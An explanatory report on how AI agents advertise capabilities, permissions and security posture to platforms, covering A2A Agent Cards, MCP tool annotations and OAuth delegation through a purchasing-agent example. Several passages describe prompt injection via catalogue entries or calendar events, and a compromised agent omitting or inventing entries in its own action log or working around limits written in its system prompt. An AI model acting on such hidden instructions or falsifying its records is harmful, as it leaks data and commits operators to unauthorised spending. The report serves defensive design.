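# How AI agents could report their capabilities, permissions and security posture to platforms

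## What would an AI agent report, and who wants to know?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with limited human supervision, using other programs as tools, such as a web browser, a database, a payment service or an email account. Companies increasingly run agents on other people's systems, and the owners of those systems want to know what an agent can do, what it is permitted to do and how secure it is. Several file formats and draft standards now exist for reporting this information. Most of the reports come from the agent itself or from whoever built or runs it, so the system's owner has to decide how far to believe them.

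*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) divides an agent into five parts: the model, a memory, the design patterns that structure its reasoning, the tools, and the guardrails that control its behaviour. Code around the model, which developers call scaffolding, runs these parts in a loop. It sends the model the task and the results so far, executes the next step the model gives, and returns the outcome to the model. Because so much of an agent sits outside the model, a platform learns little from the model's name alone. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that two agents from the same underlying system can have different tools and behave differently on different prompts.

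### A purchasing agent on another company's platform

Suppose a furniture maker runs a purchasing agent. The agent reads supplier catalogues, places orders and emails suppliers through an online marketplace owned by another company. The furniture maker has authorised orders of up to €5,000 each from suppliers on an approved list. The marketplace is the platform, meaning the service whose systems the agent acts on. Its governance layer admits agents, sets what they may do and records what they did.

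Governance layers vary widely in practice. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, existing governance products monitor agents as they run, enforce policies and produce compliance reports, but developers install them as libraries inside the agent's own process. Some platforms have much less. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examined the hosting platform Agentverse and found that a hosted agent either ran or did not, with no permissions limiting what it could read, call or change. All agents under one account shared the same passwords and keys, and the only record of their actions was a rolling log.

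Whoever runs an agent can in principle see everything that goes into it and comes out, but the marketplace, like any service, sees only the requests that reach it. It may not even know that it is dealing with an agent. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that many people give an agent their own login, and a business may then struggle to tell the agent from the person.

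With better information, the marketplace could take precautions. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that a party who knew a system was unusually vulnerable to attack might review its actions or decline to deal with it. A common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a dishonest supplier could add a line to a catalogue entry telling the purchasing agent to order ten times the quantity. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US and four other countries issued joint guidance on agents. Its scenarios, according to Enterprise Security Tech, include compromised agents with excessive permissions approving payments or changing contracts while the audit logs look normal.

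This information also matters after something goes wrong. The marketplace can cancel the agent's key and block its network address, but the agent may keep operating on other services, and the furniture maker may not notice. Someone then has to find out who runs it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing such agents through marker phrases and a search on the vendor's side, without requiring every agent to register in advance.

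Platforms most need a report when they cannot judge an agent's action by examining the action alone. The marketplace needs no report to confirm that an order form is complete or that the payment has cleared, because it can check these itself. Similarly, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that someone who receives an agent's code can test it without knowing how reliable the agent is in general.

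### Capability, permission and posture

Capability is what an agent is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. Permission is what it has been authorised to do, by whom and within what limits. Posture, a term from IT security, is the agent's current security condition: its software versions, tools, credentials, safeguards and monitoring.

The purchasing agent's capabilities, permissions and security posture can each change while the other two stay the same. In the first week, the furniture maker adds a page of instructions on how to split a large order among several suppliers. This gives the agent a new capability, but its spending limit, software and keys stay the same. In the second week, the finance department raises the limit from €5,000 to €20,000. The agent could already fill in an order form for €20,000, so only its permission has changed. In the third week, an engineer copies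 the agent's access key into a log file that the whole IT department can read. This worsens the agent's security posture but doesn't change its abilities or authority. NIST lists configuration files and logs among the places where people leave such keys unprotected.

An agent's capabilities and security posture often change together. If the furniture maker gives the agent a tool for reading PDF quotations, the agent can do more, but an attacker also has more software to exploit. Keeping the categories separate still matters to the marketplace, because a list of tools is easy to misread as a list of permissions. An agent with an email account can write "we accept your terms" to a supplier even if it has no authority to bind the furniture maker. Nor does authority to spend €20,000 show that the agent will spend it well. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*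 reports that NIST's guidance makes a related distinction between what an agent has permission to do and what it decides to try.

### Three sources of a self-report

People use the word "self-report" for statements with very different origins.

A developer can describe an agent in a file that platforms can fetch. For the purchasing agent, the file would list its tools and its order limit. The Agent Card of the Agent2Agent protocol is a file of this kind. The file contains what the developer knew and chose to mention when writing it, and it can become outdated without anyone noticing. Chan and colleagues observed in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system card, the document that describes the model and its tests, since the first release.

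While the agent runs, the software around the model can also record which tools are loaded, their versions, and which calls the agent makes and when. This is closer to a measurement, since nobody has to remember or describe anything. Its reliability depends on where the recording software runs. *AgentKernel* points out that any code running in the same process as a governance library can, in principle, bypass it. Akidau et al. (2026), in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, add that if the record depends on the agent reporting its own actions, a compromised agent can omit, invent or alter entries.

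The third source is the model's own answer. Anyone who can message the purchasing agent can ask for its spending limit and get a fluent reply. The model generates that reply from its training and its current input, and it cannot inspect the system around it unless a tool lets it. The input has a maximum length, and Wibowo and Polyzos describe how a long conversation can push out the instructions at the beginning, including safety rules. If the €5,000 limit was among them, the model may then give a different figure. A planted line in a catalogue could also change the answer. This is the easiest kind of report for a platform to get, but the platform should give it the least weight.

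### Declaration, evidence and enforcement

If the developer writes in its file that the purchasing agent places no order above €5,000, that is a declaration. A year of order records would be evidence for it, and so would an auditor's test in which the agent turned down larger orders. The limit is enforced if the marketplace's checkout rejects any larger order from this agent, whatever the model produces.

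Developers often write an agent's limits into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before it starts work. A limit written there works only if the model follows it, so it is a declaration, though it is easily mistaken for enforcement. Akidau et al. argue that such limits fail with both weak and strong agents, because an unpredictable agent ignores the instruction and a capable agent with direct access to a service can construct a request that gets around it. They conclude that the agent, its process and the tools it calls should all be treated as untrusted, so limits have to be enforced somewhere the agent cannot reach.

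A platform has less need to trust an agent's declarations when it can enforce limits itself. If the checkout caps orders at €5,000, it hardly matters to the marketplace whether the declared limit is true. But a platform can enforce limits only on what passes through its own systems. If the furniture maker promises that its agent deletes confidential price lists after use, the marketplace cannot enforce that promise, because the lists are stored on computers it does not control. It has to rely on the declaration and any evidence that comes with it.

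### JSON, hashes, signatures and tokens

Most declarations about agents are in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values and that both people and programs can read. A very short one for the purchasing agent might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Purchasing agent",
  "operator": "Example Furniture Ltd",
  "tools": ["read_catalogue", "place_order", "send_email"],
  "order_limit_eur": 5000
}
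```

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If the marketplace keeps the hash of the file above, it can tell later whether anyone has edited the file, but not what they changed.

A digital signature also links a document to its signer. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature from the document's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the text is true, since the furniture maker can sign a file that contains the wrong order limit.

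An access token is a string that a service issues and the agent attaches to its requests in place of a password. A token can limit, for example, which functions the agent can use and for how long. Many are bearer tokens, which the service accepts from anyone who presents them. NIST warns that bearer tokens do not prove identity, because a thief with a copy gets the same access as the agent. It gives the same warning about API keys, which are simpler and usually grant broader access.

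### What Chan and co-authors proposed

The idea that agents should carry information about themselves owes much to three papers by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and various co-authors. The first, *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024), covered how society could learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. One of its three measures was an agent identifier attached to what an agent sends out, for instance as a header on a request to a service. Chan and colleagues called the further information that could go with the identifier an "agent card". The Agent2Agent protocol now also uses that name for its own file.

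Chan and colleagues suggested that the card could describe the underlying system through test results, past incidents and the other models it depends on. For the particular agent, it could give the goal, the tools, the permissions (such as administrator rights on a computer), any set lifetime, and how easily a human can oversee it. It could also name the user, the developers and the company supplying the computing power. A service provider might use the card to refuse requests that lack certain security guarantees. A regulator with reports of a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut the agent down. Members of the public might only want to know that they had dealt with an agent. Chan and colleagues thought the detail should grow with the risk of the activity, since a fuller card takes more work to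 compile and intrudes more on the user's privacy.

*IDs for AI Systems*, from June 2024, describes an ID made up of attributes and a unique string for one instance of a system, roughly one user's session. Chan and colleagues compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to find that aircraft's maintenance history. They suggest that companies running AI systems begin with three attributes: the system card, a database of incidents, and links to the instances that created this one or that it created. These links would let an investigator trace a scam from one of many sub-agents back to the agent that launched them. Service providers, users and other agents would receive the ID directly during an interaction, and auditors and regulators could obtain it afterwards.

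The same paper gives four conditions for a recipient to trust an ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, come from its stated author and belong to the instance that presents it, and the recipient must trust that author. Signatures and encrypted connections help with the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet because an attacker can copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent. An ID that meets all four conditions can still contain errors, because an honest author can make mistakes. The paper does not address that problem.

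Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments with IDs rather than requiring them everywhere. They thought services should still admit systems without an ID, perhaps allowing them fewer requests in a given time. They saw the strongest case for IDs in large financial transactions and contact with humans. The purchasing agent emails people, and would fall under both if its spending limit were high enough.

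In January 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* turned to claims that someone could certify. Chan and colleagues listed an agent's tools, its capabilities after any later modification, its authorised degree of autonomy, and its handling of sensitive information. They wanted certificates because developers and users can already make claims about their agents, but the other side may be unable to assess those claims. They conceded that some properties may be impossible to verify, in which case a certificate would create false confidence.

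Officials and experts have become more interested in identifying agents since then, but they don't agree much on its purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the 2025 paper and calls infrastructure for identifying agents increasingly important, though standardising protocols is still among the main difficulties. After the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, Flanagan (2026) still asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what doing so would mean for the people they act for.

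The three papers by Chan and co-authors also cover security posture less than capabilities and permissions. Their lists name capability and permission. The papers mention that a service provider may demand security guarantees, but no list has an entry for software updates or for how an agent stores its keys. The marketplace would learn from such a card that the purchasing agent can place orders, but would learn nothing about the access key in the log file.

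## How do agents and tools advertise what they can do?

A developer can advertise an agent by publishing an Agent Card under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a separate format for describing the individual tools an agent uses. Both formats have fields for abilities, but neither has a standard field for a spending limit or the state of an agent's security.

A2A lets agents from different companies give each other work. Google released it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 and joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

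Under A2A, a client sends a task to a server, which carries it out and returns the result. Either can be an agent. The client has no access to the server's model, memory, tools or plans, so it relies on the card to determine whether the server suits the task and how to reach it. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) calls the card a contract for starting an interaction.

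A2A requires servers, but not clients, to have a card. The purchasing agent normally places orders on the marketplace as a client, so it doesn't need one. But if the furniture maker also wants suppliers' agents to send quotations to its agent, that agent also acts as a server, and the furniture maker has to publish a card, which the marketplace can also read.

### The fields of an Agent Card

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives an agent card eight required fields and six optional ones. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, sorted these fields by whether they contain free text that a language model reads.

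| Field | Required? | Contents | Free text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | The agent's name | Yes |
| `description` | Yes | What the agent is for | Yes |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | The agent's addresses and message formats, in order of preference | No |
| `version` | Yes | The agent's version number | No |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Optional protocol features that the agent supports | No |
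| `defaultInputModes` | Yes | File types the agent accepts | No |
| `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | File types the agent returns | No |
| `skills` | Yes | Tasks the agent can do, with descriptions and examples | Yes |
| `provider` | No | The organisation behind the agent and its website | Yes |
| `documentationUrl` | No | A link to further documentation | No |
| `securitySchemes` | No | Ways for a caller to log in to the agent | No |
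| `securityRequirements` | No | Which of those logins a caller needs | No |
| `signatures` | No | Digital signatures on the card | No |
| `iconUrl` | No | A link to an icon | No |

The division is a little rough, since an entry for a login method or a protocol extension can also include a written description.

The name of the `capabilities` field is misleading, because its four possible entries all concern the exchange of messages rather than the tasks an agent can do. `streaming` means that the agent can send partial results while it works, and `pushNotifications` means that it can contact the client at an agreed address when a task's status changes. `extendedAgentCard` means that callers who log in can get a longer card, and `extensions` lists additions to the protocol that the agent supports.

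Clients can at least check these entries easily. Ghumare describes `capabilities` as a promise, because an agent that does not declare push notifications must return a specific error to any request for them. A client can therefore test that entry with one request.

An agent's `skills` field lists what it can do. Each skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and keywords, and skills may also have example requests, file types and login rules of their own. The A2A specification describes skills as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at", but it has no field for a success rate or for the tests behind that expectation. It also has no common vocabulary for skills. One developer may write "procurement" and another "buying supplies", so a client matching a task to an agent has to use a language model or keep its own list of which agent handles what. Ghumare advises developers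 to treat the examples as closer to product copy than to documentation, since other agents read them when deciding where to send work.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe how this choice happens. A user gives a task and the addresses of possible providers to an orchestrator, an agent that chooses other agents and hands tasks to them. The orchestrator fetches the providers' cards and puts the free text into its model's input. The model picks an agent, and the orchestrator sends it the task. No person has to read the cards, so the choice can depend on wording that a developer wrote to attract work, or on instructions that an attacker planted in them.

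The two fields with "security" in their names are also easy to misread, because they cover only how a caller proves its identity to the agent. The caller might use an API key, or OAuth 2.0 or OpenID Connect, which are common standards for granting access and logging in. A supplier can learn from these fields which key to present to the purchasing agent, but not where the furniture maker keeps the agent's own keys or when anyone last updated its software.

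### A card for the purchasing agent

A short card for the purchasing agent could look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Purchasing agent",
  "description": "Buys materials for a furniture maker.",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Furniture Ltd",
    "url": "https://furniture.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agents.furniture.example/a2a",
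      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": {
    "streaming": false,
    "pushNotifications": true
  },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "supplierKey": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": {
        "location": "header",
        "name": "X-API-Key"
      }
    }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [
    { "schemes": { "supplierKey": { "list": [] } } }
  ],
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
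  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "handle-quotations",
      "name": "Handle quotations",
      "description": "Compares quotations for timber, fittings and fabric, and orders from the best one.",
      "tags": ["purchasing", "furniture", "quotations"],
      "examples": ["Our price for 200 oak boards is attached."]
    }
  ]
}
```

The list under `securityRequirements` holds scopes, which are named rights that a caller's login must include, such as "submit quotations". The list is empty here because the API key has no scopes. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the same protocol, shows where scopes fit in the structure.

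This card shows the marketplace's governance layer which company claims to run the agent, what the company built it to do and which version is running. It also lists where to send the agent messages and which key is needed to send them. This information could help the marketplace contact the right company after a problem.

The governance layer receives no information about the furniture maker's €5,000 cap on orders or its restriction of the agent to approved suppliers. The card also has no fields for the underlying model, the tools connected to it, safeguards such as a clerk who approves large orders, or test results. It stays the same when the furniture maker raises the limit or leaves the agent's access key exposed. If the agent gets new instructions for splitting orders among suppliers, the developer might add a skill to the card, but the protocol does not add it automatically.

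The furniture maker could write the limit into the description: "Places orders of up to €5,000." A model or a person could read it, but the marketplace's software would have no fixed place to look for the number. An extension would provide one. Each extension has an identifier and can have its own settings, and the developer can mark it as required, so that a client must understand it before proceeding. Jones and Blount give the example of the Universal Commerce Protocol, which uses an extension to add structured checkout data to A2A messages. The marketplace and the furniture maker could similarly agree on an extension for order limits, but other platforms could not use it until they supported it too.

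Logging in may not reveal the missing information either. If `extendedAgentCard` is true in the public card, a client can get a login and request a longer card, which may list more skills. But the longer card has the same fields as the public one, so a spending limit would still need free text or an extension.

Storyteq, a software company that uses an earlier version of the card, warns developers in its documentation not to expect fields for tools, permissions or the choice of model. It controls access to tools separately, through a key for each agent. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* keeps only the standard card's name, description, interfaces, version and skills. A governance layer that relied on this trimmed version would lack the provider's name, the login rules and any signatures.

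### Three ways to find a card

An agent's client may look for other agents before it starts a task or while it is working on one. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, counts reading a settings file or a fixed web address at startup as discovery before the task, and querying a directory when a need arises as discovery during it.

A2A supports three ways to find an agent's card, which are a fixed address, a registry and direct configuration. With a fixed address, the marketplace requests `/.well-known/agent-card.json` from the domain of the furniture maker's agent server, and the server returns the card. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* recommends this method for public agents because any program that knows the domain can find the card without registering anywhere. Older guides use the file name `agent.json`, which the project replaced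 in July 2025.

Clients often keep a copy of a card to avoid fetching it every time. The server can specify how long the copy stays fresh, and after that the client can check whether the card has changed. The check uses a label that the server attaches to the card, which it may compute from the card's contents or simply from its `version` field. If the server uses the version, and the developer edits a skill without changing the version number, the client will treat its old copy as current.

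When a program arrives at the checkout, the marketplace must already know which domain it comes from to look up a card at the fixed address. Even if the marketplace finds a card on that domain, this does not show that the program is the agent the card describes.

A registry is a directory of cards. The furniture maker registers its card, and a client asks the registry for agents with certain skills or features. The registry returns matching cards or links to them. Its operator can decide whom to admit, and can show a full card to business partners and a shorter one to the public. A company might use a private registry to keep track of its own agents. A2A does not specify how registration works or what a query looks like, so a client written for one registry may not work with another. In September 2026, Ghumare still listed the lack of a standard registry among A2A's gaps.

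Direct configuration is the simplest method. An engineer at the marketplace enters the card, or its address, in the marketplace's settings. This suits two companies that already work together, and it avoids choosing among strangers. But the engineer has to add each new agent by hand, and may have to change the settings when the furniture maker changes its card.

### Searching with Agentic Resource Discovery

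With any of these methods, someone has to know where to look. According to Microsoft's introduction to Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a person finds an agent or tool, judges whether it is useful and trustworthy, connects it, and keeps the connection up to date. ARD is a draft standard that would let software search for agents and tools instead.

Today, most models choose among tools by reading every description in their input. That works for ten tools, but the descriptions of thousands would not fit. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes moving the search to a service outside the model. The service could compare entries by the publisher's identity, compliance information, typical requests and patterns of use, and pass only the best matches to the model.

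If the furniture maker used ARD, the process would run as follows:

1. The furniture maker publishes a catalogue file, `ai-catalog.json`, at a fixed address on its own domain. The file lists the purchasing agent under an identifier that includes the domain name.
2. Search services visit the domain, read the catalogue and add the agent to their indexes.
3. A timber supplier's agent asks one of these services for "an agent that accepts quotations for oak boards". It can add filters to narrow the search.
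4. The service returns a ranked list of entries, with a score from 0 to 100 for how closely each entry matches the request.
5. The supplier's agent picks the purchasing agent and contacts it through A2A, using the login method that its card requires.

API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* stresses that publishers keep their entries on their own domains and don't have to submit them to a central registry. API Evangelist also notes that a service only has to offer search, and that ARD leaves connection and login to the agent's or tool's own protocol. A search score of 95 means that an entry's wording closely matches the request, not that the agent works well.

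The catalogue ties an entry to a domain, which helps a client identify its publisher. The operators of the search service and the client must still decide whether to trust that publisher. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* describes a larger role for Google's Agent Registry inside companies, where it can also control which outside services agents may contact and fix a tool to an approved version so that it does not change unnoticed.

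ARD entries are more flexible than Agent Cards because publishers can add terms from vocabularies outside the standard. A search service indexes the terms it recognises and keeps the others. The furniture maker could therefore include a term for its order limit, but buyers and sellers could search by that term only on services that recognised it.

Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* reports that eleven companies, including GitHub and Hugging Face, published the draft specification on 17 June 2026. Version 0.91, dated 26 August, was still a proposal. By then, GitHub had built it into Agent Finder, a search function in its Copilot assistant, and Hugging Face had built it into a tool called Discover, according to InfoQ (2026). Jennifer Marsman, an engineer at Microsoft, told readers to expect many search services, each with its own index and ranking,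 rather than a single global catalogue.

### How many cards are public?

For now, search services would find very few Agent Cards on the open web. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried to fetch a card from each of 36.1 million registered domains taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 310 distinct valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

The true number of agents with cards is probably higher. The check required all eight fields of version 1.0, so it excluded agents that offered only the previous format, which had a single `url` instead of `supportedInterfaces`. A probe of registered domains could also miss a card on a subdomain, such as `agents.furniture.example`, and could not find cards that companies keep in private registries or enter directly in their settings.

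Private use may explain much of the contrast with the industry's own figures. The Linux Foundation announced in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol and that several industries used it in production. But an organisation can support A2A without publishing a card, so the two counts measure different things. Based on this probe, a platform that tried to look up unknown visitors by their public cards would rarely find one.

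### How MCP describes a tool

While A2A describes the agent that receives a task, MCP, which Anthropic created, describes the tools an agent uses. An MCP server offers tools, and the application that runs the agent connects to it as a client. For example, if the marketplace runs an MCP server with one tool for reading catalogues and another for placing orders, the furniture maker's application connects to the server and receives a description of each tool.

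A tool's description starts with its name, such as `place_order`. The input schema lists what a call must contain, which for an order might be a supplier, an item and a whole number for the quantity. Software can check a call against the schema and reject it if the quantity isn't a whole number. The description also explains in text what the tool does, and the agent's model reads this when choosing a tool. None of these parts shows whether a particular agent has permission to place an order.

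Since March 2025, a server has also been able to add annotations, which are short labels for how a tool behaves. One of them, `title`, is just a display name. The other four are true-or-false labels:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, beyond just adding to it | true |
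| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | true |

If a server leaves out all four labels, a client should by default assume that the tool can change things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the protocol's maintainers explain that they made the labels optional to keep things easy for developers. As a result, many servers have none, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults.

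MCP's tool descriptions travel in a different direction from the Agent Card, with the marketplace describing its tools to the furniture maker's agent. The marketplace learns nothing from this about other tools the furniture maker has connected, such as the agent's email account. It would see those tools' annotations only if the furniture maker shared the agent's full tool list, which A2A does not require.

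### Labelling two of the purchasing agent's tools

The marketplace could describe its two tools in this way:

```
[
  {
    "name": "read_catalogue",
    "description": "Searches supplier catalogues.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "query": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["query"]
    },
    "annotations": {
      "readOnlyHint": true,
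      "openWorldHint": true
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "place_order",
    "description": "Places an order with a supplier.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "supplier": { "type": "string" },
        "item": { "type": "string" },
        "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
      },
      "required": ["supplier", "item", "quantity"]
    },
    "annotations": {
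      "readOnlyHint": false,
      "destructiveHint": false,
      "idempotentHint": false,
      "openWorldHint": true
    }
  }
]
```

`read_catalogue` changes nothing, so the labels about destruction and repetition don't apply to it. It is an open-world tool because suppliers write the catalogue entries. Repeating a `place_order` call would create a second order, so that tool is not idempotent.

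Suppose the furniture maker trusts the marketplace's server and has set its client to run read-only tools automatically and ask a person about everything else. When the agent calls `read_catalogue`, the client runs it without asking. The tool's open-world label also leads the client to treat the returned text as untrusted, since a supplier could have hidden instructions in it. When the agent calls `place_order`, the client pauses and shows a clerk the supplier, item and quantity so that the clerk can approve or stop the order. If the clerk approves it but the connection fails before a confirmation arrives, the client should check whether the order went through before sending it again.

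With a server it did not trust, the client would have to disregard the labels and ask about both tools.

The label `destructiveHint: false` on `place_order` is accurate, because an order adds a record and deletes nothing, and the maintainers advise developers to use `false` for tools that only add things. But the order may commit the furniture maker to paying €5,000, and a client that requests human approval only before destructive calls would let it through. If the marketplace had left the label out, the same client would have requested approval, because the default is `true`. None of the four labels covers spending money, so a cautious client should request approval before any call that isn't read-only.

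### Why the labels are only hints

All four names include the word "hint" because MCP's specification does not guarantee that an annotation describes a tool correctly. Under the specification, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A dishonest server can label a tool as read-only and delete the user's files when the agent calls it.

According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review of the annotations how a client could use a label it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. In the end, the designers made every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much to rely on it, based on what the client knows about the server.

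That compromise works best when the client has a good reason to trust a server. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login can base firm rules on their labels, because it controls both ends. For a server just downloaded from the internet, the labels are at most useful background. The maintainers report that most clients assume users trust any server they have installed. In March 2026, clients used the labels most often for confirmation prompts, but no MCP client showed the labels in the prompt where a user approves a call, or let users filter tools by them.

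Even accurate labels leave out risks that arise when an agent combines tools. The maintainers use software developer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow a malicious instruction in a web page or email and send private data to an attacker. Researchers demonstrated this by putting instructions in a Google Calendar event and using an agent that had a calendar MCP server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer.

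The purchasing agent has all three abilities, since it holds confidential price lists, reads catalogue entries written by suppliers, and can send emails. A dishonest supplier could hide a request for competitors' prices in its catalogue. The catalogue tool's read-only label would be correct, and the email tool's labels could be accurate too. The danger comes from having both tools and the price lists in the same session, so the client would have to consider them together to notice it.

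A client could use annotations as one input for rules about whole sessions, such as a rule that blocks open-world tools after the agent has opened private data. This would stop the purchasing agent from sending emails once it had read the price lists, but also from reading catalogues or placing orders. The furniture maker would probably want a more precise rule, but the four existing labels don't give a client enough information to write one. For example, they don't identify private data.

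The maintainers also warn against using annotations where a user needs a guarantee. An annotation doesn't make the model resist hidden instructions. To ensure that an agent can't send price lists to outsiders, the furniture maker should restrict the agent's network connections or run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what software can reach.

### Proposals for more labels

By March 2026, developers had submitted five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. The two most advanced were drafts. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of them together, on trust and data sensitivity, after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. The other would add a broader set of labels for governance and for what users see. Three earlier-stage proposals would each add a single label: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. Several of the five would help a client notice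 when a session combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

Users disagree about how much they want tool annotations. According to the Model Context Protocol post, developers of highly autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as a nuisance and rely on sandboxes instead. Large companies want many more annotations than exist today. GitHub's read-only mode, which the maintainers consider the closest existing product to filtering by annotation, had attracted about 17% of users.

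The maintainers have deliberately kept the list short, and they suggested several tests for anything new. They first ask what a client would do differently because of the label. The existing four pass, since a client can skip a prompt, show a warning, retry a failed call or examine the output more carefully. Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, said he could not see how the labels in an early draft of the governance proposal would change a client's behavior.

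They also ask whether a label is useful when the server might deliberately supply a false one. A wrong title causes little harm, but a wrong read-only label could lead a client to skip a prompt the user needed. They value labels that help clients reason about combinations of tools more than labels that describe a tool in isolation.

The maintainers recommend putting information that matters only to one company in `_meta`, an existing field for developers' own data. The furniture maker could use it to mark tools that spend money if it controlled both the server and the client. Off-the-shelf clients would ignore the mark, but the company could find out whether it was useful before proposing it for everyone.

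A new working group, with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare, Anthropic and elsewhere, planned to consider the proposals together. It would also discuss whether annotations should cover a tool's results as well as the tool itself, and whether a client should work out some annotations while the agent runs. A result from `read_catalogue` could then have its own warning that it contained text from an unknown supplier.

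The maintainers' last test is whether a label is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. They argue that if a label is useful only when it is true, the information belongs in the system that grants access or runs the software. The furniture maker's €5,000 limit fails this test as an annotation, because a client or platform that relied on a false limit could approve an order that nobody had authorised.

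## How can an agent show what it is permitted to do?

If the furniture maker put its €5,000 limit in its Agent Card, the marketplace could not check it. The developer who edits the card may not know the finance department's current limit, and an attacker who breaks into the web server can change the number.

An access token is better evidence because it comes from whoever grants the permission. The issuer gets approval from someone entitled to give it, then usually signs the token, so the agent can't raise its own limit without invalidating the signature. The token also expires. It can still be wrong if the issuer's records are wrong or if the person approved more than they intended.

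### Delegating a purchase through OAuth

OAuth 2.0 lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends using it for agents instead of inventing a new protocol. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and its six authors work at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta.

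Suppose Maria, a buyer at the furniture maker, wants the purchasing agent to restock screws for at most €500. She has an account on the marketplace, which runs an authorization server that issues tokens and an order service that accepts them. The delegation works as follows:

1. The agent works out that it needs to read catalogues and place orders. It sends Maria's browser to the authorization server with a request for those two rights and a €500 limit.
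2. Maria logs in, preferably with a passkey, which fake login pages can't steal. She sees what the agent is requesting and approves it.
3. The authorization server sends a code back to the agent through her browser.
4. The agent presents the code to the authorization server and proves its own identity with its own key. The server returns an access token.
5. The agent attaches the token to each catalogue search and order.
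6. The marketplace checks the token and either carries out the request or refuses it.

The first step takes some judgement, because Maria's instruction was only "restock the screws". Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to translate it into specific rights before asking for access, but their draft doesn't include a method. If the agent asks for too much, only Maria and the authorization server's rules can stop it.

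The contents of a simplified token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.marketplace.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.marketplace.example",
  "client_id": "purchasing-agent",
  "sub": "maria-7731",
  "scope": "catalogue.read orders.create",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "marketplace_order",
      "max_total_eur": 500
    }
  ],
  "exp": 1796126400
}
```

The `iss` field names the issuer, and `aud` names the service that should accept the token. The `client_id` field identifies the agent, and `sub` identifies Maria. The number after `exp` is the expiry time, here noon UTC on 1 December 2026.

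The marketplace chooses the names and meanings of its scopes. `orders.create` allows the agent to place orders but doesn't limit their value, so the €500 limit goes in `authorization_details`, an OAuth extension for more detailed permissions. The marketplace also defines that format. Another marketplace might call the same right `purchase` and record the limit differently, so a platform can't easily interpret a token from somewhere else.

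When the agent orders €300 of screws, the order service verifies the issuer's signature and checks that `aud` contains its own address, the token hasn't expired, the scope covers orders and the amount is within the limit. Kasselman and colleagues also require the service to consider both the agent and the user. Some tokens are random strings with no readable contents, so the order service has to query the authorization server to find out what they allow.

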